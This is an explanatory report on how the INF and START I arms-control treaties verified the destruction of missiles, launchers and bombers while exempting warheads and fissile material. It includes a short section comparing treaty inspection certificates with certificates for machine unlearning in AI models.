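# Destroying Nuclear Missiles and Bombers While Keeping the Warheads, and What It Implies for Certifying Machine Unlearning

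## What are the parts of a nuclear weapon, and which parts did the treaties limit?

A nuclear weapon system consists of a small explosive device, the warhead, and the means of delivering it to a target. The means of delivery include bombers, submarines, rockets as tall as a six-storey building, and the silos and trucks that launch them. Over several decades, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed treaties to cut their nuclear forces and let each other check the cuts. The treaties mostly cut the means of delivery. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 (INF) and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I), inspectors confirmed the destruction of missiles, launchers and bombers. Neither treaty required anyone to destroy warheads or the uranium and plutonium inside them.

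Going through the parts of one weapon makes it easier to see which ones the treaties limited. This section uses the American W87 warhead, which flies on the Minuteman III, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) still in service. The missiles that the INF Treaty abolished had shorter ranges, but the ballistic ones had the same kinds of parts.

### One weapon, from the metal outward

A nuclear weapon has fissile material at its centre, a metal that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most weapons use uranium-235 or plutonium-239, both of which are hard to get. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share (enrichment) is so slow and costly that the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016) ranks it among the central barriers to building a bomb. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors produce it as a by-product,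 and heavily shielded plants then separate it out with remote-handling equipment.

The metal goes into the pit, the core of the warhead's first stage. The pit is the size of a bowling ball, according to Sarah Scoles's *Behind the Scenes at a U.S. Factory Building New Nuclear Bombs* (Scientific American, December 2023). Chemical explosive surrounds the pit and squeezes it from all sides when it fires. Denser metal needs less mass to keep a chain reaction going, so a pit that was safely below the threshold crosses it and fission begins. X-rays from this first stage, or primary, then heat and compress a secondary stage, where forms of hydrogen fuse. Neutrons from the fusion split atoms in a surrounding layer of uranium, and this fission generally supplies more than half of the weapon's energy.

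Pits are very hard to replace once the factory has closed, but a country that keeps its finished pits needs neither the factory nor more plutonium. A plant at Rocky Flats, outside Boulder, Colorado, could make thousands a year until 1989, when violations of environmental rules led to a federal raid and then permanent closure. Los Alamos made 31 between 2007 and 2013. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has planned for 80 a year from Los Alamos and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The main building of the new plant alone has a baseline cost of $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). Scoles reports that the programme needs no new plutonium, because workers can purify and recast the metal from old weapons. The United States lacks the means to shape that metal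 in quantity.

Pits also last a long time, though nobody knows exactly how long. Those in service are already decades old. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the agency is hurrying to fix a problem that does not exist. They cite a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that the plutonium in the stockpile is aging slowly and gives no reason to doubt how the weapons would perform now. But JASON had urged restarting pit manufacture in 2019, so the case for new pits remains in dispute.

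The warhead is the complete explosive device: the pit, the chemical explosive, the secondary, and the parts that arm and fire it. The W87's exact dimensions are secret, but outside estimates put its weight at 200 to 270 kilograms. Its yield is 300 kilotons, equivalent to 300,000 tons of TNT. American factories built 525 of them between 1986 and 1988 for the Peacekeeper missile. The Air Force retired the last Peacekeeper in 2005 but kept the warheads. In 2007 it began fitting 250 of them to Minuteman III missiles, which had gone out of production before design work on the W87 began.

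A warhead on a long-range missile has to survive the fall back through the atmosphere, so it travels inside a reentry vehicle. Sandia National Laboratories' *SNL/CA Nuclear Weapons Mission* describes the W87's reentry vehicle, the Mk21, as a cone about 175 centimetres long and 55 centimetres across the base, with a carbon phenolic heat shield. Treaty texts often use "warhead" for the whole cone and its contents, but in this report the word means only the device inside.

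The missile's only purpose is to bring the reentry vehicle to the right place at the right speed. A Minuteman III is 18 metres long, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III*, and the U.S. Air Force's *LGM-30G Minuteman III* gives its weight as 36,030 kilograms. The warhead accounts for less than one percent of that weight. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* describes the flight sequence. Three solid-fuel stages burn for about three minutes. A small manoeuvring stage, the "bus", then steers to a chosen point and releases the reentry vehicle, which coasts to its target along a path determined by gravity and the air.

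Replacing a missile requires a spare or a production line. The Air Force stopped buying Minuteman IIIs in 1978 and has since relied on refurbished motors and a reserve. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists 397 deployed missiles and 261 that are not deployed.

The last part is the launcher. A Minuteman III sits in a hardened silo, connected by buried cables to an underground control centre with a crew of two. A silo cannot move, and a satellite can photograph it on any clear day. Other missiles ride on trucks, which can move but are still large. The data annexed to the treaty text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* list the launcher for the Soviet SS-20 as nearly 17 metres long and 40 tonnes in weight. Missile submarines serve as launchers at sea, and heavy bombers serve as launchers in the air. A bomber is also the vehicle, and the bombs it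 drops need no reentry vehicle.

### The three treaties

The INF Treaty came about because of the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres that the Soviet Union began deploying in the mid-1970s. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American single-warhead missiles in Western Europe and to offer talks at the same time. US president Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It gave each side three years to eliminate all its ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers, and banned both sides from ever owning any again. They finished by May 1991. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles eliminated, 2,692 in all. The United States withdrew in August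 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation.

The INF Treaty banned a class of delivery vehicle rather than a class of nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that it covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, and left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft. A truck-launched missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres was therefore illegal even if it carried ordinary high explosive, while a nuclear-armed missile of the same range on a submarine was legal. The counting rules were also based on the vehicle. If a side stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a complete missile; for a cruise missile, the airframe did. The nuclear device on its own did not count, and its owner could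 rework it for weapons outside the treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) points out.

START I limited strategic forces, the long-range weapons with which each country could strike the other's homeland. Unlike INF, which banned all the missiles it covered, START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 6,000 warheads. Gorbachev and US president George H. W. Bush signed it on 31 July 1991, but the dissolution of the Soviet Union that December delayed its entry into force until 5 December 1994. It expired in December 2009.

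Each side worked out its total under the 6,000 limit from its missiles and bombers, rather than by counting actual warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) lists the rules. Each reentry vehicle on a missile counted as one warhead. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles also counted as one, however many bombs it could hold. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for such cruise missiles counted as ten, and each of the first 180 Soviet or Russian ones counted as eight. The same fact sheet credits the treaty with the dismantling of 80 percent of the world's strategic nuclear weapons by 2001. This is best not taken literally, because START I took weapons out of the count by removing the vehicles that carried them and did not require anyone to dismantle a warhead.

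Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the successor, New START, in April 2010, and it was in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, and 1,550 deployed warheads. It came closer to counting real warheads, since inspectors could check how many were on a particular missile, but each bomber still counted as one warhead, and warheads in storage had no limit. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. When the treaty expired, the two countries had no shared limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades, according to Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. In late September 2026 the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin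 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

### How each side checked the other

Diplomats call a country's own satellites and remote sensors its "national technical means" of verification. INF forbade each side to interfere with the other's, or to conceal things from them. It also made some missiles easier to see by satellite. Six times a year, for up to three years, either government could name a base for the other's long-range truck-mobile missiles and ask for the missiles there to be displayed. The owner then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles out, and had to leave them in plain sight until twelve hours after the request.

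The two governments exchanged data so that each knew what its satellite pictures ought to show, which made the pictures much more useful. When they signed the INF Treaty, they gave each other lists of their missiles and launchers at each base, with map coordinates. For example, the lists included 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers at Greenham Common in England, and nine SS-20s and nine launchers at Postavy in what is now Belarus. They updated the lists every six months and reported each movement of a missile within 48 hours after it ended.

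The real novelty of the 1987 treaty was on-site inspection. American and Soviet teams spent part of 1988 checking the initial lists. Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, until the right lapsed in 2001. Inspectors attended the destruction of the missiles. They could also permanently monitor the gates of one factory on each side, a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. START I kept all three tools and added more kinds of inspection. New START allowed 18 inspections a year.

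These methods suit large objects that exist in known numbers and are kept at known locations, such as 40-tonne launchers. A warhead in its cone is no longer than a person is tall and can be stored in any locked building. Without the cone, it is smaller still.

### Machine unlearning and its certificates

An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of them. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge, such as one person's records or instructions for making a weapon. The sure way to do this is to train a new model without that material, but this is very expensive for a large model. Developers therefore try cheaper adjustments to the existing model, and someone must then check whether they worked. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a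 survey of these checks, divides them into behavioural methods, which judge the model's responses to chosen inputs, and parametric methods, which examine its internal numbers.

An unlearning certificate is a statement to a regulator, auditor or customer that named data or knowledge has been removed from a model. (Researchers also use "certified" unlearning to mean a method with a mathematical guarantee, but a certificate in the sense used here may rest on much less.) An outside checker generally has no copy of the model trained without the data to compare against, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) observes, and so has to reason from observable effects. If the only check is to ask the model direct questions, a pass shows only that direct questions no longer retrieve the material. Similarly, an INF inspector at the destruction of an SS-20 could confirm that the missile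 was gone, but had no right under the treaty to ask what became of its three warheads. The two cases may differ in ways that matter, but both raise the question of what verified destruction of the carrier shows about the thing it carried.

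## What did INF and START destroy, and what could be taken out first?

Each treaty had a protocol that set out how to destroy a missile, launcher or bomber. These protocols were mostly lists of what to cut and where, and they determined which parts a government had to destroy and which it could keep. The INF protocol is the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*.

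### One Pershing II

The Pershing II was an American ballistic missile with two solid-fuel stages and one nuclear warhead. The United States had 120 deployed in West Germany, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. The INF Treaty required each side to withdraw whole units, so each missile left its base with the rest of its battery. The other side received at least 30 days' notice of the destruction date.

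The main exemption is in Section II, paragraph 3 of the protocol: before a missile reaches the elimination facility, "its nuclear warhead device and guidance elements may be removed." The guidance elements are the instruments that track the missile's position and steer it. American technicians could therefore take out both with no Soviet inspector present, and the protocol set no conditions on where the parts went next.

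At the facility, a Soviet inspector confirmed and recorded the type and number of items to be destroyed. Workers then burned the stages or blew them up. Before a burn, an inspector checked that the stage carried no measuring instruments, presumably so that the owner could not use the fire as a motor test, and then watched until the burning was over. Workers also destroyed any nozzles and motor casings that survived the burning or explosion.

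Workers also had to crush or flatten the missile's front section, or nose, "minus nuclear warhead device and guidance elements". Paragraph 3 made removal before the journey optional, but this wording meant that any nuclear device still in the missile had to be removed before the front section was crushed or flattened.

Workers destroyed the launcher in a similar way, and some of its equipment could survive too. They had to remove the launch support equipment from the chassis but didn't have to destroy it. They also removed the erecting mechanism and cut each of its components, and then the chassis, into two roughly equal pieces. The cuts had to avoid "assembly joints", where the manufacturer had fastened parts together. A workshop could rejoin parts separated at a joint using the original fittings, but a beam cut through the middle is harder to repair, and the repair is easier to notice.

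The rule on joints served the second of the two aims that open Section II. The first was to establish reliably how many items of each type a side was destroying, and the second was "to preclude the possibility of restoration of such items" for purposes contrary to the treaty. The same sentence lists the items: missiles, stages, front sections, launch canisters, launchers, transporter vehicles, erectors and launch stands, along with training versions of some of them. The list omits the nuclear device and the guidance elements, so the agreement to prevent restoration did not cover them.

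Owners had to crush, flatten, cut in two or blow up even their training missiles, which were full-scale inert dummies, but they did not have to do any of this to a working nuclear device.

A government could also get rid of up to 100 of its intermediate-range missiles by firing them during the first six months, and up to 15 missiles by making them unusable and putting them on permanent display. The fired missiles flew unarmed, so the government kept their warheads too.

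### The SS-20 and its truck

The entry for the Soviet SS-20 is more explicit, requiring workers to crush or flatten the front section "including reentry vehicles, minus nuclear warhead devices". Destroying a missile with three reentry vehicles therefore left three flattened cones and three intact nuclear devices.

The same exemption covered reentry vehicles whose missiles were outside the treaty. West Germany owned Pershing IA missiles, American forces held their warheads, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised to scrap the missiles unilaterally. The protocol set aside the last fifteen days of the three-year period for a country to bring home and eliminate reentry vehicles "released from existing programs of cooperation". The ordinary procedures applied, so the United States could keep the nuclear devices from these too.

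The SS-20's launcher was destroyed less thoroughly than the Pershing II's. Soviet workers cut up the erecting mechanism, but they only had to shorten the truck by at least 0.78 metres behind the rear axle, so it could still be driven. The rule for the SS-23, a shorter-range missile, was similar, and the Soviets welded sections back onto some of its vehicles after elimination was complete. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items* gives this episode as the reason for a new rule in START I. Under that rule, workers had to cut the severed piece of chassis in two, and nobody could attach anything to the truck to lengthen it again. The Soviet Union kept the right to use the trucks for other purposes, which it had wanted for economic reasons.

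### What the inspectors signed

When the work was finished, a representative of the owning country and the leader of the foreign inspection team signed a statement confirming that workers had completed the procedures in the protocol, and recording the type and number of items that had gone through them. For Pershing IIs, they were in effect confirming that a given number of missiles had gone through the steps listed for that type.

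The signatures were strong evidence about the missiles, because the inspectors had identified the items beforehand, could bring up to 20 people, and watched the destruction. But they were no evidence about the nuclear device. The team leader did not attest that anyone had dismantled or stored it, or even that the missile had ever carried one. Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting, verifying or dismantling warheads, beyond separating them from the missiles.

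The signatures were not a judgment on compliance either, because only governments could decide whether the other side had kept the treaty. If inspectors saw a departure from the procedures, they could remind their escorts of the need for strict compliance. They could also note ambiguities in their report, which had to be factual.

START I narrowed the statement further. Under INF, the team leader confirmed that the elimination procedures were complete, but after the destruction of a mobile ICBM under START I, the team leader confirmed only that the team had completed its inspection, in a "factual written report" of what it had observed. Officials in the capital then analysed the report before their government reached a judgment. But START I also gave every mobile ICBM a unique identifier, which inspectors read before the destruction began, so a report could refer to a particular missile.

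### One Russian word for two objects

The INF Treaty did not destroy warheads, but someone who read it in Russian could fairly conclude that it did. The Russian text uses one word, *boyegolovka* (literally "combat head"), where the English text uses two different terms. Hadley (1998) traced how the treaty's translators handled the word in *Just What Exactly is a Warhead?*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories. The English text has "reentry vehicles" where the protocol orders the elimination of *boyegolovki*, and "warheads" where the treaty deals with how many a missile carries.

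The negotiators needed a term for the explosive alone, so they coined *yadernoye zaryadnoye ustroistvo*, or "nuclear warhead device". Paragraph 3 allowed the owner to take out this device. Hadley concluded that INF arguably destroyed warheads, in the sense of *boyegolovki*, although the explosive parts survived.

Hadley was worried about the next treaty, START III, whose outline Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on in Helsinki in March 1997. The English statement uses "strategic nuclear warheads" both for the ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 and for what was to be destroyed. The Russian statement uses *boyezaryad*, a word closer to the explosive charge itself, for the ceiling, but *boyegolovka* for the destruction. Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, told reporters that the talks would cover "actual warhead destruction as opposed to simply systems destruction". Hadley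 pointed out that, on the INF precedent, either side could satisfy the text by removing the nuclear devices and crushing the empty cones. She could not establish what the Russian negotiators had meant, though she thought they had chosen the two words on purpose. The two countries never concluded START III, so they never had to settle the question.

START I had defined its terms more carefully. The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, has separate entries for "reentry vehicle" and "warhead." A reentry vehicle is the part of the front section that can survive the fall through the atmosphere and is designed to deliver a weapon. A warhead is "a unit of account" for the limit of 6,000. In the alphabetical Russian list, the two terms are numbers 8 and 9, where *boyegolovka* and *boyezaryad* would come, so the Russian text probably used a different word for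 each. But neither definition refers to the nuclear device alone.

### START I let the reentry vehicle leave whole

The US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996), an amended version of the text signed in 1991, sets out START I's rules for destruction. The rules were most detailed for ICBMs built for mobile launchers. Before inspectors examined such a missile, the owner had to remove its reentry vehicles. The owner could also remove the guidance and control electronics, the propellant, the small engines of the bus, and the penetration aids, which help reentry vehicles get past missile defences.

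The inspectors then measured the missile to confirm its type. After that, the owner could take out anything else not on the list for destruction. The list covered the stages with their nozzles and casings, the bus, the launch canister, and what was left of the front section, including the platform that had held the reentry vehicles.

START I required less of the weapon to be destroyed than INF had. INF required the owner to flatten the cone after removing the nuclear device. START I let the owner remove the cone intact with the device still inside, because the treaty's term "reentry vehicle" covers any weapon the cone contains. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items*, nothing in the treaty restricted the use of reentry vehicles after removal. The owner could take them off at a maintenance facility months before the missile was sent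 to be destroyed.

Even the missile could survive if it was based in a silo or submarine. The *START I Treaty* limited the number of these missiles deployed but not the number in storage, so a government that destroyed a silo could store its missile. If the government chose to eliminate the missile too, Article VII let it use any method that left the missile inoperable. The other side could check that the launcher was destroyed, and for silos it could do this without inspectors. Workers dug the silo out to a depth of at least eight metres, or blew it up to a depth of at least six, and left the hole open for 90 days so that satellites could see it.

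Owners also cut up heavy bombers in view of satellites. They could first remove the engines and any equipment that was not part of the airframe, except what inspectors needed to identify the aircraft. Workers then cut off the tail "at a location obviously not an assembly joint", separated the wings by any method, and cut the fuselage in two where the wings had been attached. The bomber stopped counting toward the treaty's limits as soon as its tail was off, and the owner had 60 days to finish the cutting. The procedure did not cover the bombs and cruise missiles the aircraft had carried.

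### Warheads as a unit of account

A START I warhead was an accounting unit, so the treaty had rules for how many to "attribute" to each missile and bomber. For missile types already in service, the two governments agreed on a number for each type and listed it in the treaty's database. Inspectors could check that a deployed missile had no more reentry vehicles than its attributed number, but a missile with fewer still counted as having the full number.

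For a new type of missile, the number was the most reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. To stop a country from testing a powerful missile with only one or two, the negotiators added a minimum based on the missile's throw-weight, the weight it could lift. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, also by the US government, gives the example of a new missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms whose lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 100 kilograms. The minimum is 40 percent of the throw-weight, or 440 kilograms, divided by 100, which gives 4.4 and rounds down to four warheads.

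The gap between the accounts and the real weapons was widest for bombers. The first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, but the treaty allowed each to carry up to 20. Beyond 150, each counted as the largest number that any bomber of its type could carry. Take a hypothetical force of 160 B-52H bombers, all equipped for 20 missiles:

| | Bombers | Treaty warheads per bomber | Treaty total | Missiles they could carry |
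|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 150 | 150 | 10 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Remainder | 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Whole force | 160 | | 1,700 | 3,200 |

The treaty would count 1,700 warheads on an American bomber force that could carry 3,200 nuclear cruise missiles, leaving up to 1,500 uncounted. The Soviet Union had a similar allowance. Its first 180 such bombers counted as eight warheads each but could carry up to 16, which left as many as 1,440 weapons uncounted. Both governments knew this and accepted it as a compromise.

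Attribution also let a country "cut" thousands of warheads without dismantling one. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 308 heavy ICBMs, each counted as ten warheads, or 3,080 in total. START I allowed 154 of these missiles, or 1,540 warheads, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove at least 22 launchers a year until it reached that limit. Each silo it destroyed lowered its count by ten warheads. The Soviet Union kept the reentry vehicles from that silo's missile, with the nuclear devices inside them, and the treaty had no further rules about them.

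### Downloading

A country could also lower its warhead total without destroying any missiles, by removing some warheads and agreeing to a lower warhead count for that type of missile. This was called downloading. Negotiators worried that the country might later put the warheads back, because the missile could still carry its original load, so START I allowed downloading only within limits.

Neither side could take credit for more than 1,250 downloaded warheads at any one time. The United States could download the Minuteman III and up to two other existing types. The Soviet Union could download the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and up to two other types. At most 500 of each side's 1,250 could come from those other types, and no missile of those types could be reduced by more than four warheads. The treaty banned downloading new types and the Soviet heavy ICBMs. It also barred either side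 from keeping ICBMs of the same type with different attributed warhead numbers at one base, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart.

Some downloading also required new hardware. The reentry vehicles sit on a platform at the top of the missile, and empty places on the platform make it easier to put warheads back. For the Minuteman III, the United States had to destroy the old platform and fit a new one whenever it reduced the missile's attributed number. For the other types, this applied only if the number fell by more than two, so a missile that went from eight warheads to six could keep its old platform.

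The negotiators never defined "reentry vehicle platform" or worked out exactly what a country had to destroy to meet this requirement, so each government could decide for itself based on the missile's design. The treaty also provided no means of verifying the destruction.

By the Soviet account, the SS-N-18 had already been through this process. In 1987 the two sides had agreed to count it as seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet representatives told the Americans that every SS-N-18 now had three, and that the Soviet Union had destroyed all the platforms built for seven. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to US secretary of state James Baker, adding that the new front ends could not carry more than three. The negotiators listed the missile in the database with three warheads and counted the other four against the Soviet allowance of 1,250, so every 100 deployed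 SS-N-18s used up 400 of it. Once the treaty was in force, American inspectors could confirm that a deployed SS-N-18 had no more than three reentry vehicles, but they relied on Shevardnadze's letter for the destruction of the old platforms.

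## Why were warheads and fissile material left out?

The United States insisted on exempting warheads, and during the INF talks it refused several Soviet requests for both sides to destroy them. Reagan's officials then had to defend the refusal in the Senate against a conservative Republican who thought the treaty exempted the wrong part of the weapon. They gave several reasons, some of which are hard to reconcile.

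### "Zero means zero"

Clarke and Socor record that Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva, said Moscow would insist on physically destroying both missiles and warheads. At the time, the Soviet Union still wanted to leave the shorter-range missiles for later talks.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote a secret history of the negotiations for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Its executive secretary, Staples (1988), circulated the history as *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"*. According to this history, the Soviet draft treaty of April 1987 covered the American warheads on West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. In July Gorbachev agreed to abolish both classes of missile worldwide, but one of his government's conditions was that the United States eliminate its warheads, including those for the Pershing IIs and the ground-launched cruise missiles.

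The quarrel became public that September. Max Kampelman, the chief American arms negotiator, told reporters that the destruction of specific warheads would be "totally unverifiable". He and Secretary of State George Shultz both said that the talks were about missiles. Vladimir Petrovsky, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, said in Bonn that the Soviet position had always been "Zero means zero", with no missiles and no warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Pose New Obstacle to Accord*, the United States would take the Pershing IA warheads out of West Germany but refused to say what it would do with them.

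It is doubtful that Moscow cared much about the warheads themselves. The history that Staples circulated treats the demand as a way to gain leverage over the West German missiles. That is the American side's reading, but the order of events supports it. In mid-September the foreign ministers agreed in Washington that each owner would remove the nuclear devices and guidance elements before destroying the rest. Soviet negotiators then reopened the question, and raised it again when the ministers met in Moscow on 22 and 23 October. There the Americans offered a text committing the United States to bring home and eliminate the reentry vehicles from the West German missiles. Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze tentatively accepted it, and the two sides settled the wider question on the September terms.

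The State Department's record of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation*, shows that Shevardnadze still listed "procedures for the destruction of warheads" among the problems for the experts to solve. He was speaking through an interpreter and may have used *boyegolovka*, the treaty's Russian word for the whole reentry vehicle. If so, the treaty did include the procedures he asked for.

The Soviet proposals were also weak on verification. *New Soviet Plan May Delay Arms Pact* (Los Angeles Times) describes a plan to remove and scrap every warhead first and destroy the missiles later. The Soviets offered no way to confirm the removal and would have kept launch crews with the missiles in the meantime. When the Americans asked what would stop the warheads from being put back as soon as the inspectors left, the Soviets reportedly asked the Americans to trust them (*Pact Would Create Most Intrusive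 Scheme Ever to Monitor Compliance*, Los Angeles Times).

The American records do not give a Soviet motive for conceding the point. Moscow lost little by conceding it, however. It had declared 650 SS-20s with three warheads each, so it could keep up to 1,950 nuclear devices from that missile alone.

### The reasons on paper

Reagan sent the treaty to the Senate on 25 January 1988 with a State Department analysis of every paragraph. The analysis, in the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), gives three reasons for exempting warheads and fissile material. Destroying the devices "would be meaningless unless the manufacture of new such items was also prohibited". Such a ban would be extremely difficult to verify because warheads are small. Keeping the fissionable material also "conserves resources necessary to U.S. national security".

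The point about manufacture is correct but incomplete. INF banned the production of the missiles it covered, so each missile destroyed was a lasting loss. No agreement limited the production of warheads, so a government that dismantled a thousand could build a thousand more. But the replacements would have taken money, time and fissile material that a government that had kept its old warheads would not have needed. Whether destroying warheads would have been "meaningless" therefore depends on how hard they were to replace.

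The verification argument covered two tasks, one much harder than the other. The White House message is about policing a ban on manufacture, which would require inspectors to establish that no workshop in a very large country was making an object shorter than a person. Few people would dispute that this is extremely difficult. Kampelman's "totally unverifiable" was about destroying particular warheads, which in 1987 were on missiles whose locations both sides were about to declare. An inspector could have watched a device come off its missile and followed the closed container. It would have been harder to confirm that the container held a real warhead without looking inside, and the two governments later ran trials on this problem. Kampelman may have been right about the methods of 1987, but no one had shown that destroying the warheads was totally unverifiable.

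Satellites made missiles easier to check than warheads, but mobile missiles such as the SS-20 were still hard to count. The Defense Intelligence Agency believed the Soviets had about 1,000 SS-20s, while CIA estimates were closer to the declared 650, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*. At three warheads per missile, that gap of about 350 missiles amounts to about 1,050 warheads.

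The treaty's data memorandum gives only the maximum number of warheads that each type of missile could carry, so there was no declared warhead total to dispute. The State Department's note does not mention this, although it may be the best practical argument for the exemption. An inspector who watched 1,950 warheads being taken apart would have learned nothing about how many the Soviet Union had left. Hidden missiles posed the same problem, but officials could answer that a missile force becomes less reliable if flight tests are banned. That answer does not apply to warheads in storage.

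Officials also wanted to protect warhead designs. Time magazine reported that Kampelman, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Maynard Glitman, who had led the INF talks for their last three years, told senators that keeping the warheads would shield sensitive technology from Soviet inspectors. But the warheads could have been destroyed without letting inspectors watch. The Los Angeles Times had described such an arrangement in September 1987, in which inspectors, perhaps with Geiger counters, would confirm that the warheads were off the missiles, and each owner would then dismantle its own in secret. Secrecy was therefore an obstacle to destruction only because the Americans, after the exchange about trust, were plainly unwilling to accept dismantling without witnesses.

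Kampelman and Glitman also mentioned safety. A warhead contains plutonium packed in high explosive, so destroying it with the protocol's methods for missiles could spread plutonium over the site. But technicians can take a warhead apart indoors, and they would have to do so anyway to recover the fissile material that the government said it wanted. The danger was a reason to use a different method of destruction, which the United States already had.

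### Helms and the Foreign Relations Committee

The committee opened its hearings on the day the treaty arrived, and almost everyone expected the Senate to approve it. Shultz told the senators that "we held out until we got it." The committee's senior Republican, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, brought a 179-page list of the treaty's flaws. He called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat", waved a document stamped "Top Secret", and said the Soviet figure of 650 SS-20s was "absurdly low", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval*.

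He turned to the warheads on the second day, Tuesday 26 January, when Kampelman and Glitman testified. He said the treaty eliminated missiles but not their warheads, so the Soviets could mount the warheads from their SS-20s on other missiles. He called the missile "the carrying case" and said that "the warhead goes boom and kills you", while a missile on its own would kill you only if it fell on your head. Time reported that he called the warhead the part that "kills people and destroys property" and the treaty a "trigger for nuclear holocaust". The magazine found it amusing to hear this from one of the Senate's most conservative members, and took it as a tactic to slow ratification.

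The Los Angeles Times' *Senators Call Helms' INF Criticism a 'Red Herring'* gives the fullest press account of the replies. Kampelman and Glitman said that the treaty was about a class of missiles, that destroying the nuclear material raised safety concerns, and that saving old material was unimportant because no US-Soviet agreement prevented either country from producing more. Glitman told Helms that the treaty provided for making the warhead inoperable and that only the fissionable material inside would survive. "It's very hard to pick up this nuclear device and throw it at somebody," he said. "It's got to be carried in a missile."

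Senators from both parties also dismissed the objection. Joseph Biden, a Delaware Democrat, called it "a red herring" and "much ado about nothing", because what mattered to war and to NATO was how the warhead was delivered. Daniel Evans, a Republican from Washington state, went further and called it "a crimson whale". Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, said that "people don't use 1935 engines in 1988 Cadillac cars" and that reusing the warheads was "conceivable but hardly practical".

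Glitman was more guarded about inspection. He said the United States could not be completely sure of Soviet compliance, but a right to search anywhere in the Soviet Union would have given Soviet inspectors the same right in America. "I am happy to say we do have some secrets," he told the committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*. He was talking about sensitive sites, which would presumably have included warhead plants. The next day Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, made the same point more bluntly. He called the warhead argument "fallacious" and told Helms that his preferred kind of inspection would give the Soviets "a free run" inside North Carolina's nuclear power stations.

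Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms adviser, gave the most careful answer on whether the Soviets could move SS-20 warheads to long-range missiles: "Practically, I don't know whether it would be feasible for them to do ..." The two kinds of missile were very different systems. He conceded that the Soviets could aim long-range missiles at the European targets the SS-20s had covered, but thought this would waste expensive weapons (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*).

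### How good were the replies to Helms?

Glitman's memorable line about throwing the device did not address Helms's argument. Helms agreed that a warhead needs a carrier, but he claimed that the Soviets had other carriers. They did, since the treaty did not cover their intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles or bombers.

A few months earlier, in April 1987, Moscow had called for the removal of the American warheads from West Germany's missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1987) explained that the missiles would be useless without them and that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty barred West Germany from obtaining its own, so West Germany could not replace the warheads. The superpowers could make both missiles and warheads, and INF barred them from replacing the missiles but not the warheads. This ban on replacement is a better defence of the treaty than Glitman's because it explains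 why destroying the missiles mattered even though the warheads survived.

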